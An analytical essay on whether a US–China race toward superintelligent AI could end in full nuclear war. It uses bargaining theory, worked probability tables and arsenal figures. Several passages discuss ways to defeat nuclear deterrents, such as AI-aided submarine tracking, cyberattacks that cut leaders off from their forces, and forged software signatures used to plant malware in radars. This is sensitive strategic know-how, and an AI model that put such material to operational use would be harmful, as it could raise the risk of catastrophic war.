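# Would a great-power conflict over AI become a full nuclear war? Escalation and the losing side's reaction

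## What the question asks and the argument behind it

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and each has nuclear weapons that can reach the other's cities. Some analysts think the competition could end in a nuclear war. They argue that if one country came close to building AI far better than humans at nearly every kind of thinking, its rival might expect to lose for good and attack while it still could. A war that began with a strike on a few data centres could grow until both sides had fired most of their warheads.

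Other analysts doubt nearly every step of that argument. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine three scenarios and judge the probability of war low in absolute terms. They also think a country is more likely to start such a war to keep a monopoly on the technology than to stop a rival from getting one. Sarah Kreps, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that faster AI development could make relations between nuclear powers more stable. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even against superintelligent AI, but they still count war among the three profound dangers of racing.

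Part of the disagreement is about the stakes of the AI race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes one camp that sees the race as winner-take-all, where coming second means strategic subordination, and another that sees it as a standard technology race with ordinary economic and strategic stakes. People in the latter camp would see little reason to fight a nuclear war over it.

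### The race, and what it would mean to lose it

Companies do most of the racing, and their governments increasingly treat the result as a matter of national power. Many of the companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The next stage, superintelligence, would far surpass humans at nearly all of those tasks. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to reach AGI first. President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" China may be less eager than the US, since Rendall and colleagues see no sign yet that it is bent on racing to superintelligence.

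In December 2026, American companies are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones on the index kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds roughly two months for models that American labs have built but not released. Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed in November to set up "joint guardrails" on AI, though WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of them. The US treasury secretary said the two men had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the written statements from the talks do not mention this.

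David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes this remark as the plainest statement of the reasoning behind the race. That reasoning depends on AI taking over AI research. At present, people and AI systems improve the next model together. Once AI can handle the main research tasks alone, the country with the best AI also has the best researchers, and it can run as many copies of them as its computers allow. Each improvement in AI then makes the next one come sooner, a loop known as an intelligence explosion.

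Automating research could turn a small lead into a large one. Here the leader is the state that is ahead, and the laggard is the state that is behind and expects to lose. Suppose that automation makes research ten times faster, and that the leader reaches that speed seven months before the laggard. In those seven months the leader makes 70 months of progress at the old rate, so the laggard begins its own speed-up almost six years' worth of progress behind. The gap stays that size if both then move at the same pace, and grows if the leader's research keeps accelerating. Tenfold is only an illustration, but it isn't extreme in this literature. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think that a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI development continues without an agreement to slow down.

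Other forces limit the leader's advantage, including copying by laggards. American labs have roughly 16 times the computing power of Chinese ones, and ChinaTalk cites an estimate that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese labs recover around half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Even when research moves fast, good ideas have to go through procurement and production before they become weapons. Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3, from Beijing's Moonshot AI, was third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by September, according to the Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026).

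Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have modelled when an AI gap between rival blocs closes and when it grows beyond recovery. They compare the blocs by how advanced their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware and capital they have. In some simulations one bloc gains a runaway lead because the best AI speeds up AI research directly, and in others because wide use of AI earns the money for further investment. Under different assumptions the blocs converge, and the researchers regard many of the key factors as deeply uncertain.

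The laggard's losses are just as uncertain. It might lose market share and some military edge, as countries have in earlier technology races. Or the leader might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for it to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) set two conditions for the military form of this advantage. The jump in military power must come extremely fast, because rivals could keep up with gradual gains. The AI must also undermine nuclear deterrence, because a state that can still destroy its enemy's cities is very hard to coerce.

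Katzke and Futerman also note how American ambitions must look from abroad. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has written of democracies using AI to reach "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Officials in Beijing or Moscow who read this could easily see their own states as the losers.

### Nuclear terms and numbers

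Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. A disarming first strike destroys or disables so much of a rival's nuclear force that the rival cannot retaliate effectively. One of the main disputes is whether AI could make such a strike possible.

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger, while a pre-emptive attack comes when a state believes its rival is about to strike. Bombing a data centre to halt a superintelligence project is preventive, although Katzke and Futerman call it "preemptive". The difference matters because a preventive attacker chooses war out of fear of the future, before it is in immediate danger.

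Limited nuclear use means that a state fires one or a few nuclear weapons and holds back most of its arsenal. In a full nuclear war two states use a large part of their arsenals, including against each other's homelands. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimated the three largest arsenals as of January 2026:

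| State | Deployed warheads | Usable stockpile | Total, including retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| China | about 34 | 620 | 620 |

Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces. China's usable stockpile is about a sixth the size of the American one, and China seems to keep nearly all of it in storage. The Chinese stockpile is growing faster than any other country's, but SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) notes that even 1,000 Chinese warheads by 2030 would be only about a quarter of the current American or Russian stockpile. So if China is behind in AI, it is also much weaker than the United States in nuclear weapons. Russia is further behind in AI but has the largest stockpile, and New START, the last treaty limiting American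 and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026.

A full nuclear exchange would kill people through blast, fire and radiation, and then through hunger. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. In their model, most of the deaths come from famine, because soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail around the world. Other scientists dispute how much soot would rise high enough to do this. The estimate also does not apply directly to a war between the United States and China, because China would have far fewer warheads.

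### Three ways the race could end

In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and colleagues (2025) model how states would behave in an AI race. They assume that no international mechanism prevents states from developing dangerous AI, and they focus on fast progress, in which AI automates the main bottlenecks of AI research. From then on, everything of strategic value, including military power, depends on a single factor, how good a state's best AI is at AI research. The leader's advantage can therefore only grow, which gives each superpower a strong reason to try to reach a decisive strategic advantage first.

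If AI that powerful is feasible, the model allows three outcomes. One superpower could win and dominate the world permanently. People could lose control of the AI, and humanity could die out or permanently lose its say over its future. Or a laggard that expects to lose could attack the leader's AI programme and set off a highly destructive war between major powers.

The third outcome depends on what the laggard knows about the leader's progress. If progress is easy to predict, or if the leader fails to hide how far its programme has come, the laggard will at some point learn that it has one last chance to act. It might never learn this if the leader hides its work well. Amadori and colleagues also do not expect smaller nuclear powers to stop the race with threats. A red line around AI research would be unclear, and a state could enforce it only all at once rather than in steps, so deterrence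 would be very unreliable.

This argument depends mostly on the assumption that the lead keeps growing. If the laggard keeps catching up, as it does in some of the RAND simulations, it never faces a last chance to act. Amadori and colleagues therefore offer no detailed forecast for the case where AI stops improving before it can automate research, though they warn that even weaker AI might break mutual assured destruction, the condition in which each side can destroy the other no matter who strikes first. It would also take a further argument to show that a highly destructive war would become a full nuclear war.

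### The argument in four premises

Stated in full, the case for fearing a full nuclear war over AI runs as follows.

1. The laggard comes to believe that losing means subjugation. Belief is enough here. Rendall and colleagues note that even an unjustified fear of a disarming strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis. But the belief may never form: IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* observes that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of AI will scale up to superintelligence, and that spying on a rival's laboratory reveals much less about what its technology will do to the world.

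2. No deal can reassure the laggard, so it has reason to use force in time. This is a commitment problem: a deal fails because one side will later have both the power and the motive to break it. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* gives the example of a state that is about to build a superweapon and takes payment for a promise never to use it. Its rival has little reason to trust the promise. The first use of force might be sabotage rather than bombing, and one proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), would have states deter each other's bids for dominance by threatening exactly that.

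3. Once a state has used force, nothing reliable stops escalation, meaning an increase in the violence, scope or stakes of the conflict, whether anyone chooses it or not. There is recent evidence against this premise. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear-related roles, and SIPRI reports that both sides took steps to avoid escalation. Neither of them, however, thought it was about to lose its independence for good.

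4. Outsiders cannot predict whether events will take this path. Matt Korda of SIPRI warns that in some nuclear-armed states, as authoritarian rule tightens, nobody can assume that leaders will get accurate information in a nuclear crisis or act rationally on it.

The argument fails if any one of premises 1 to 3 is false. Someone who gave each of them even odds, assuming the ones before it held, would put the chance of full nuclear war at one in eight, and that assumes the race has already become as lopsided as the model supposes. That would still be an appalling risk, but it is far too low to support the claim that one should expect such a war.

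Premises 2 and 3 are also in tension. A laggard that was certain any attack would end in full nuclear war would gain little by attacking, since, as Katzke and Futerman point out, full nuclear retaliation threatens it about as badly as its rival's superintelligence does. In their account, the laggard attacks because it thinks it can keep the war small, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or perhaps a few tactical nuclear weapons, and because it doubts the leader would respond with its full arsenal. So full nuclear war would most likely result from the laggard wrongly believing it can control escalation. It could also result from a government choosing to risk its country's destruction rather than accept permanent defeat.

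Fear of losing doesn't always follow the evidence, which makes both possibilities harder to judge. Qian gives an example from the leading country in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*: evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind over the past year, yet many Americans still talk of China as catching up or about to win. If people in the leading country misjudge a public lead, a lagging country could overestimate or underestimate a secret one. Amadori and colleagues expect a future with fast AI progress to be easier to forecast than most of politics, because one factor decides so much of it. That may be true of the range of possible outcomes, but which one happens would depend on what a few leaders knew or believed in a particular month.

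## Whether losing the race would cost a state its nuclear deterrent

A state that lost the AI race but could still destroy the winner's cities would lose a lot, but probably not its independence. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) considers a scenario in which the United States loses. A rival with better AI would win proxy wars against the United States, which could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea but could still deter an invasion of its own territory. North Korea is in a similar position today. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic power but little ability to coerce it on issues it cares about, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed in a March 2026 interview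 with 80,000 Hours.

Premise 1, that losing means subjugation, depends mostly on what happens to the laggard's nuclear weapons. The leader might destroy them before launch, shoot down the missiles that survive, or cut the laggard's leaders off from their forces. It might also coerce the laggard so gradually that the laggard never fires.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for sound, but modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide without either crew detecting the other. AI could help find them by combining many weak signals, such as faint noises, the small magnetic disturbance around a steel hull, and wakes visible to satellite radar. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) proposes adding satellites with lasers that can detect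 even a stationary submarine down to 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine.

The answer depends largely on how much AI speeds up the science. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040 the technology would have made a century's worth of progress at the earlier pace, putting it about fifty years beyond what planners would expect it to reach by the time America's next class of missile submarines retires.

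The defender has cheap countermeasures. It can play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, jam sensors, or keep its submarines in home waters where its own forces protect them, as Russia and China generally do. Fearon's chapter in the Perry World House volume reports a suggestion that states could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans. The attacker also has almost no room for error, since one surviving submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. But according to Winter-Levy, it was never good enough for a disarming first strike.

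Mobile launchers are large trucks that carry missiles from one hiding place to another. The United States probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and AI could search them much faster. AI could help even by narrowing the area where a truck might be, because fewer nuclear warheads would then be needed to bombard that area. The defender has countermeasures, most of which require no advanced AI. It can hang netting over roads, build decoy trucks, drive faster or, in a crisis, shoot down satellites.

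Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks that superintelligence would overwhelm such defences. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, he imagines millions or billions of mouse-sized drones that slip into enemy territory and sabotage nuclear forces. He expects a lead of a couple of years to bring complete dominance and thinks that even a few months could be decisive. His main historical example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead lost 292 soldiers while destroying the Iraqi army. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the example doesn't establish whether such a lead could eliminate every missile that might hit a city.

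### How certain an attacker could be

Suppose the state that is behind has 20 mobile launchers and the leading state can destroy each one with 99% probability. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all 20 is 0.99^20, or about 82%, which leaves an 18% chance that at least one survives. With 200 launchers, the chance of destroying them all falls to 13%. To be 99% sure of destroying all 20, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.95% per launcher.

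The attempts may not be independent, because one software flaw or one clever decoy could defeat the attack on every launcher at once. If the 0.99 already includes that risk, and all the attempts succeed or fail together, the attack has a 99% chance of destroying every launcher and a 1% chance of destroying none. Complete success is then more likely than it would be with independent attempts, but failure is far worse. More realistically, the attacker would get its 0.99 from trials and simulations, which would miss any trick the defender had kept secret. If there is also a 10% chance that such a trick defeats the whole attack, the chance of complete success drops to 74%, and better accuracy against individual launchers could never raise it above 90%.

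| Strike on 20 launchers | Chance that none survives | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts, each with probability 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.2 |
| All attempts succeed together (probability 0.99) or fail together | 0.99 | 0.2 |
| Independent attempts at 0.99, plus a 10% chance that the whole attack fails | 0.74 | 2.2 |

The 10% is invented, and Fearon doubts that anyone could replace it with a reliable number. A real strike would consist of thousands of uncertain steps, carried out by sensors, missiles, software and people against submarines, trucks, bombers and silos at nearly the same moment. Nobody can rehearse it on the real target. AI might improve the simulations, but the attacker would struggle to tell whether they had become more accurate or more misleading. Fearon accepts that AI could raise the odds of a successful strike against today's forces, but he expects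 the threatened state to respond and thinks AI is unlikely ever to give an attacker high confidence against a well-prepared arsenal.

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, makes a stronger claim in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. As Fearon reports it, the attacker must combine data from many sensors into one accurate picture of where every weapon is, and this may be computationally intractable. That means no computer could do it in a usable time, especially if the defender keeps adding decoys. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far, and his caution seems right. Intractability results usually concern exact solutions to the hardest versions of a problem, and better sensors could give the attacker an easier version. Fearon's argument doesn't depend on Geist's claim, though, because even if AI could solve the problem in principle, a leader might still doubt the answer too much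 to act on it.

How much doubt is too much depends partly on what the attacker counts as success. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Most academic theorists reply that even a small surviving force makes victory meaningless. If a strike destroyed 90% of China's 620 warheads, 62 would remain. Pimpale adds that accurate, low-yield weapons might cut deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands. That would weaken one moral restraint on striking first, but the attacker would still face the surviving warheads.

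### Shooting down the missiles that survive

Missile defence would not have to stop a whole arsenal if a first strike had already destroyed most of it. In the example of 20 launchers with independent attempts, if each surviving launcher fires one missile and the defence stops 90% of missiles, the chance that nothing gets through rises from 0.82 to 0.98. The added 10% risk that the whole first strike fails lowers this to 0.89, because the defence would then face all 20 missiles.

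The defence would have less than 30 minutes to track missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound, pick out the warheads from the decoys and hit them. AI could help with each task and make interceptors cheaper. Pimpale regards cost as decisive. A defender who needs a $10 million interceptor to stop a $1 million missile loses the arms race, but wins it if AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 and the laggard's costs stay the same. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, since much of the money in aerospace pays for engineering, testing and paperwork.

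A tenfold saving may not be enough. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on how AI might overcome deterrence, puts the number of space-based interceptors needed to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile soon after launch at more than 1,600. So many are needed because the interceptors orbit the Earth, and only a few are close enough to help at any moment. Aschenbrenner points to an Iranian attack on Israel in which defenders intercepted 99% of 300 missiles. If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, three would still have gotten through at that rate.

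Even a perfect shield would stop only missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean. Fearon notes that smugglers bring huge volumes of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and a desperate state could bring in small nuclear devices the same way. Goldstein and Salib describe another threat, in which a weaker state hides a large stockpile in a remote place and threatens to set it off there, hoping that fear of nuclear winter will restrain its enemy. These responses preserve deterrence in ways that make accidents and theft more dangerous.

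### Cutting leaders off from their weapons

A cyberattack could disable early-warning systems or stop launch orders from reaching the forces. The attacker would probably gain minutes or hours, and would need that time to destroy the weapons themselves. The American command network has more than 150 separate systems, and some states' command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. The attacker could not test its malware on the real network without risking discovery, and the victim might take the intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack.

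Retaliation may not require a surviving government. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after judging that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to trigger retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. Goldstein and Salib expect that fear of AI could lead more states to adopt such "dead hand" systems or give more people the authority to launch. With either change, killing the leadership would be less likely to prevent retaliation, but the risk of a launch that no national leader wanted would rise.

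Fearon's first defence against hacking is to keep systems physically separate from outside networks (an air gap). Some orders have to travel by radio, and for those he suggests combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes that both sender and receiver hold.

Recent discoveries have made the part of this answer about encryption less certain. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography protecting the internet. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

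Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. These systems include military command and control and weapons equipment, and some of the hardware may be impossible to update after purchase, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported that the NSA spoke of a "significant threat", while the NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

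None of this shows that anyone can read or forge a nuclear launch order. Neither the companies nor the agencies have said whether any state's nuclear forces rely on the affected algorithms. The printed code tables would also remain secure after a mathematical breakthrough, because random codes have no structure to exploit. If each order must carry a fresh eight-character code of random letters and digits, an attacker has one chance in 2.8 trillion of guessing it, and would instead have to steal the table or corrupt someone who holds it.

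Still, the findings are a reason not to depend on encryption alone, because they show that AI can find flaws in widely trusted systems. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had already described a better attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, though the attack affects no system in use. Weak digital signatures could be a problem even behind an air gap. Equipment often checks a signature to confirm that new software comes from its maker, so an attacker who could forge one might get malicious software into a radar or radio during maintenance.

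The companies told the US government first, and they won't say exactly when they made the discoveries. Planners in Beijing and Moscow now know that the US government can learn about such a flaw before they do, and they cannot tell how long it has known about one.

### Coercion that never triggers retaliation

The leading state might leave its rival's arsenal intact but make it useless. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives the example of an American government that wants China to accept Taiwan's independence. The United States builds overwhelming conventional forces, spreads propaganda to convince Chinese elites that they would lose a war over Taiwan, and sabotages Chinese industry in ways it can deny. None of these steps alone seems worth a nuclear war to China. The best precedent is the Soviet Union, which collapsed with its arsenal intact after a costly arms race with a richer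 rival.

The leading state can't know which demand the laggard won't tolerate. That may depend on a ruler's pride or fear of losing power. AI might predict or manipulate such reactions, but the laggard's rulers could use their own AI advisers to check what they are told. Sanctions, cyberattacks and propaganda have so far worked poorly against nuclear-armed states. Gradual coercion could still subjugate a state over many years, which would make premise 1 true. But the state might never face an obvious last chance to attack, so a sudden war would be less likely.

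### How long deterrence would last, and for whom

According to the essay, deterrence mainly gives the state that is behind in AI more time. Doubt about whether a first strike would work protects that state for now, and it uses the time to build more decoys, launchers and unusual delivery systems, which create new doubt. It can keep doing this if it has strong AI of its own, but otherwise it eventually falls too far behind.

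Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into military advantage with how fast the threatened state adapts. If the state adapts more slowly, it is vulnerable for a time. It would probably notice a rival filling the oceans with sensors or building thousands of interceptors. It might not notice if the rival's AI suddenly became much better at analysing data the rival already collected. Armies, however, are slow to adopt even excellent technology, because they have to test it, rewrite their doctrine and train people to use it.

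Fearon's argument is the stronger one for the next several years, because hiding weapons is cheap and finding all of them requires equipment that nobody has built. A fast intelligence explosion would make that conclusion much less certain, especially for a state that was slow to respond.

The essay concludes that the United States probably could not overcome China's small deterrent even if it reached AGI first, because China could use its own AI to improve its forces and resist manipulation. Russia is safer than China today because its arsenal is larger and more varied, but its position could weaken unless China or another country supplied it with computing power and models. The smaller nuclear powers have fewer warheads and less varied arsenals. Britain keeps all of its weapons on submarines, so a breakthrough in undersea detection would threaten its entire deterrent. North Korea depends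 on China for coal and food, which gives Beijing influence over it without having to disarm it.

### Believing oneself vulnerable

A government can't easily check that its submarines are still hidden, because a fleet that a rival is quietly tracking looks the same to its owner as one that nobody has found. A mistaken fear of being disarmed is enough for premise 1. Pimpale expects such fear to lead states to enlarge their arsenals and prepare to launch on warning (before enemy warheads land), even before anyone finishes building the sensors and interceptors. Conversely, Pruet and colleagues note that a state has less reason to strike first if it thinks it has time to respond.

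The leader and the laggard would also view the same odds differently. In the example of a strike with a 74% chance of destroying every launcher, the leader faces a 26% risk of nuclear retaliation, which would deter almost any government. The laggard faces a 74% chance of losing all its launchers whenever the leader chooses to strike. So even if Fearon is right that the leader would never dare to strike, the laggard could still believe it was about to lose its independence.

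## Why a state that expects to lose might attack first, and whether promises could stop it

War might not help a government that expects to lose its independence, since attacking could simply bring the same defeat sooner and kill millions of its people. The state ahead in AI could also offer the laggard something better than war, such as a share of the wealth from AI and a promise to leave it alone. Premise 2 is that the laggard could not believe such an offer, so it has reason to use force while it still can.

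### Why a deal should beat a war

War destroys things both sides want. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) therefore asked why states don't avoid this destruction by agreeing in advance on roughly the result they expect from fighting.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 to each. Each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war, and fighting would do each of them damage worth 0.1. War is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each side, so both would prefer any split between 40:60 and 60:40. If the damage to each were 0.5, as it might be in a nuclear war, war would be worth nothing to either, and both would prefer practically any split.

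A rising rival, or the lack of a world government, gives states a motive to fight but doesn't explain why they fail to reach these deals. Fearon found three explanations that work even if leaders are rational. One is that states have private information about their own strength and resolve, and reasons to bluff about it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while Japan's chief of staff gave his side even odds. Japan could not correct the Russians without revealing how it planned to win, and the Russians would have had no reason to believe it anyway.

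Another explanation is the commitment problem, on which premise 2 rests. The last is that the prize can't be divided. Fearon finds this less convincing, because states can usually trade something else or take turns, and Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that it isn't a separate explanation at all. The two states could draw lots with the same odds as a war, and both would do better than by fighting, but the loser of the draw could refuse to accept the result. A decisive strategic advantage looks like an indivisible prize because only one state can hold it, but the real obstacle to a deal is that nobody could make the winner share the benefits.

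AI would probably make private information a bigger problem. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had broken into its systems. Both sides could then expect to win. In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Owen Cotton-Barratt adds that a state with a secret technological lead may have no safe way to prove it, because even a small demonstration would give its rival a chance to learn and respond.

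Better information could prevent some of these wars, but it can also trigger a war that stems from a commitment problem. Powell's example is Britain in 1939, which became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of Hitler's aims. A state that was behind in AI might react the same way if its spies confirmed that the leading state was months from superintelligence.

### Why the speed of the shift matters

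The lagging state can still do great damage now, before the leader becomes far stronger. To prevent an attack, the leader can hand over everything in dispute now, but it can't commit itself to how it will act in later years.

Powell shows that bargaining breaks down when power shifts between one round and the next by more than the two states would save by not fighting. If the states are patient, the declining state fights when the drop in its chance of winning, multiplied by the share of the prize that would survive a war, is larger than the share that war would destroy.

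Suppose the laggard's chance of winning falls from 40% to 5% at once, and war would destroy a tenth of the prize. The test gives 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.315, which is more than 0.1, so the laggard fights. If the same fall comes in seven steps of five percentage points, each step gives 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, which is less than 0.1, so the mechanism no longer forces a war. It also doesn't force one if the fall is sudden but war would destroy half the prize, because 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175, which is less than 0.5.

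A shift is gradual in this sense only if the two states can renegotiate while it happens. Diplomats might keep pace with a 35-point fall spread over seven years, but an intelligence explosion that took seven months might be over before the two sides had agreed on what to negotiate.

A similar problem arises when the disputed thing is itself a source of power, such as high ground on a border, because each concession makes the other side stronger and invites another demand. Powell describes a model by Fearon in which the weaker state never fights, as long as small concessions lead only to small changes in power. Each new demand leaves it exactly indifferent between giving in and fighting, so it gives in. War can follow if one concession causes a sudden jump in power. A leading state whose AI improved steadily could therefore take a great deal from a lagging one without ever giving it a good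 enough reason to fight.

An advantage to striking first can also make peace unstable. Suppose each state has a 70% chance of winning if it attacks and a 30% chance if it waits for the other to attack. According to Fearon, no peaceful deal is stable if this gap of 0.4 exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war. Powell treats this as another sudden shift in power, because a state that decides not to strike gives the advantage to its rival. If nuclear war would cost each side 0.5, the combined cost is 1, and no gap could exceed it. But a disarming first strike would also cut the attacker's own costs, so the survival of nuclear forces matters here too. Fearon doubts that this motive often causes wars by itself. He finds that even in July 1914, leaders didn't reason that one side would always want to attack first whatever they agreed.

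### A worked example

A simplified version of Powell's model shows what the laggard's decision depends on. In each period, say a year, two states divide benefits worth 1.

- p is the laggard's chance of winning a war now, where winning means stopping the leader's bid for dominance for good.
- q is its chance of winning later, once the leader has its advantage.
- c is what war costs the laggard per period.
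- s is the harm of subjugation per period, over and above receiving none of the benefits.
- d is the weight the laggard gives to next year compared with this year.

If the laggard attacks now, it can expect (p − c)/(1 − d) in total. If it waits, it gets at most 1 this year, which would mean that the leader conceded everything. From then on it either submits, which is worth −s a year, or fights from a weak position, which is worth q − c. It attacks now if

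(p − c)/(1 − d) > 1 + d × max(−s, q − c)/(1 − d)

The table uses p = 0.4, q = 0.05 and d = 0.9, and shows how the decision changes with the harm from war and the harm from subjugation. A value of 0.5 for the harm from war represents the risk that the war goes nuclear.

| Cost of war (c) | Harm of subjugation (s) | Value of attacking | Value of waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | Attack |
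| 0.5 | 0 | −1 | 1 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | −1 | −1.7 | Attack |

With nuclear costs, the decision changes when s passes about 0.22. This threshold is low, since subjugation could change the decision even if it were less than half as bad as the war.

The formula understates the harm of a failed attack, though. It counts only the damage from the war, but a laggard that attacks and loses would probably also suffer the subjugation it was trying to avoid. With that harm included, weighted by the 60% chance of defeat, attacking is worth −1 − 6s, while waiting is worth 1 − 9s. The laggard then attacks only if s exceeds about 0.67, three times the earlier threshold.

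War may not settle the matter for good either. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that theories of this kind do not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. A state that has lost its data centres can rebuild them and will be angrier. Suppose the attack in the first row of the table achieves only a delay, after which the laggard gets nothing. Attacking is then better than waiting only if the delay lasts at least four years.

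A further assumption is that the leader will later take everything the laggard can't defend. But in Powell's own model, the leader can credibly promise whatever it would rather concede than fight for. If a later war would still destroy half the prize, fighting would be worth 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 to the leader, so it could credibly leave the laggard up to 0.525. If the leader could win with almost no destruction, it could credibly leave only about 0.05. Premise 2 therefore depends heavily on premise 1, because the leader has a reason to honour its promises while the laggard keeps weapons that would survive a first strike.

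### How sure the laggard would have to be

The example also assumes that the laggard will certainly be subjugated if it waits. Suppose instead that it sees some chance of keeping 0.4 of the benefits every year. If war would cause nuclear damage and defeat would bring subjugation, the harm from subjugation needed to make the laggard attack rises quickly as subjugation from waiting becomes less certain.

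| Laggard's estimate of the chance of subjugation if it waits | Harm of subjugation (s) above which it attacks |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 1.12 |
| 80% | 2.27 |
| 67% or less | It never attacks |

The last row holds however terrible subjugation would be, because the laggard has a 60% chance of losing the war, and losing brings the same subjugation. Attacking makes sense only if waiting carries a clearly higher risk. The numbers are invented, and a real cabinet would argue about them in much vaguer terms, but it would have to compare these two risks.

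A laggard that expected war to do less damage would attack at a lower perceived chance of subjugation. If s is 1, it attacks once it puts that chance above about 92% when the damage from war is 0.5, and above about 60% when the damage is 0.1. A government that wrongly believed it could keep the fighting small might therefore attack on evidence that would not persuade a better-informed one.

Burdette and Demelash, who estimate that the overall risk is low, examined what would push leaders towards an attack over AGI. According to the newsletter Import AI, they find an attack most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, and also expect rapid change and lasting gains for whoever develops it first. Speed and permanence matter because, as Powell argues, a slow shift leaves time to bargain and a temporary lead may not be worth a war.

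Burdette and Demelash find that the more likely attacker is a state protecting a monopoly on AGI, which is plausible. Such a state knows what AGI is worth, and may have better weapons and less to fear from retaliation. Cotton-Barratt likewise thinks that if new technology favours attackers, a state that is clearly ahead might strike to stop its rival from developing anything dangerous. Promises made to the state that is behind would not prevent a war that the leading state started.

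RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* describes how uncertainty about what AGI will be like might strengthen the pressure to act early, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and timing are unclear. In the example above, uncertainty mostly restrains the laggard, because the harm from war is much more certain than the benefits. That would change if the laggard thought it was about to lose its last chance to attack.

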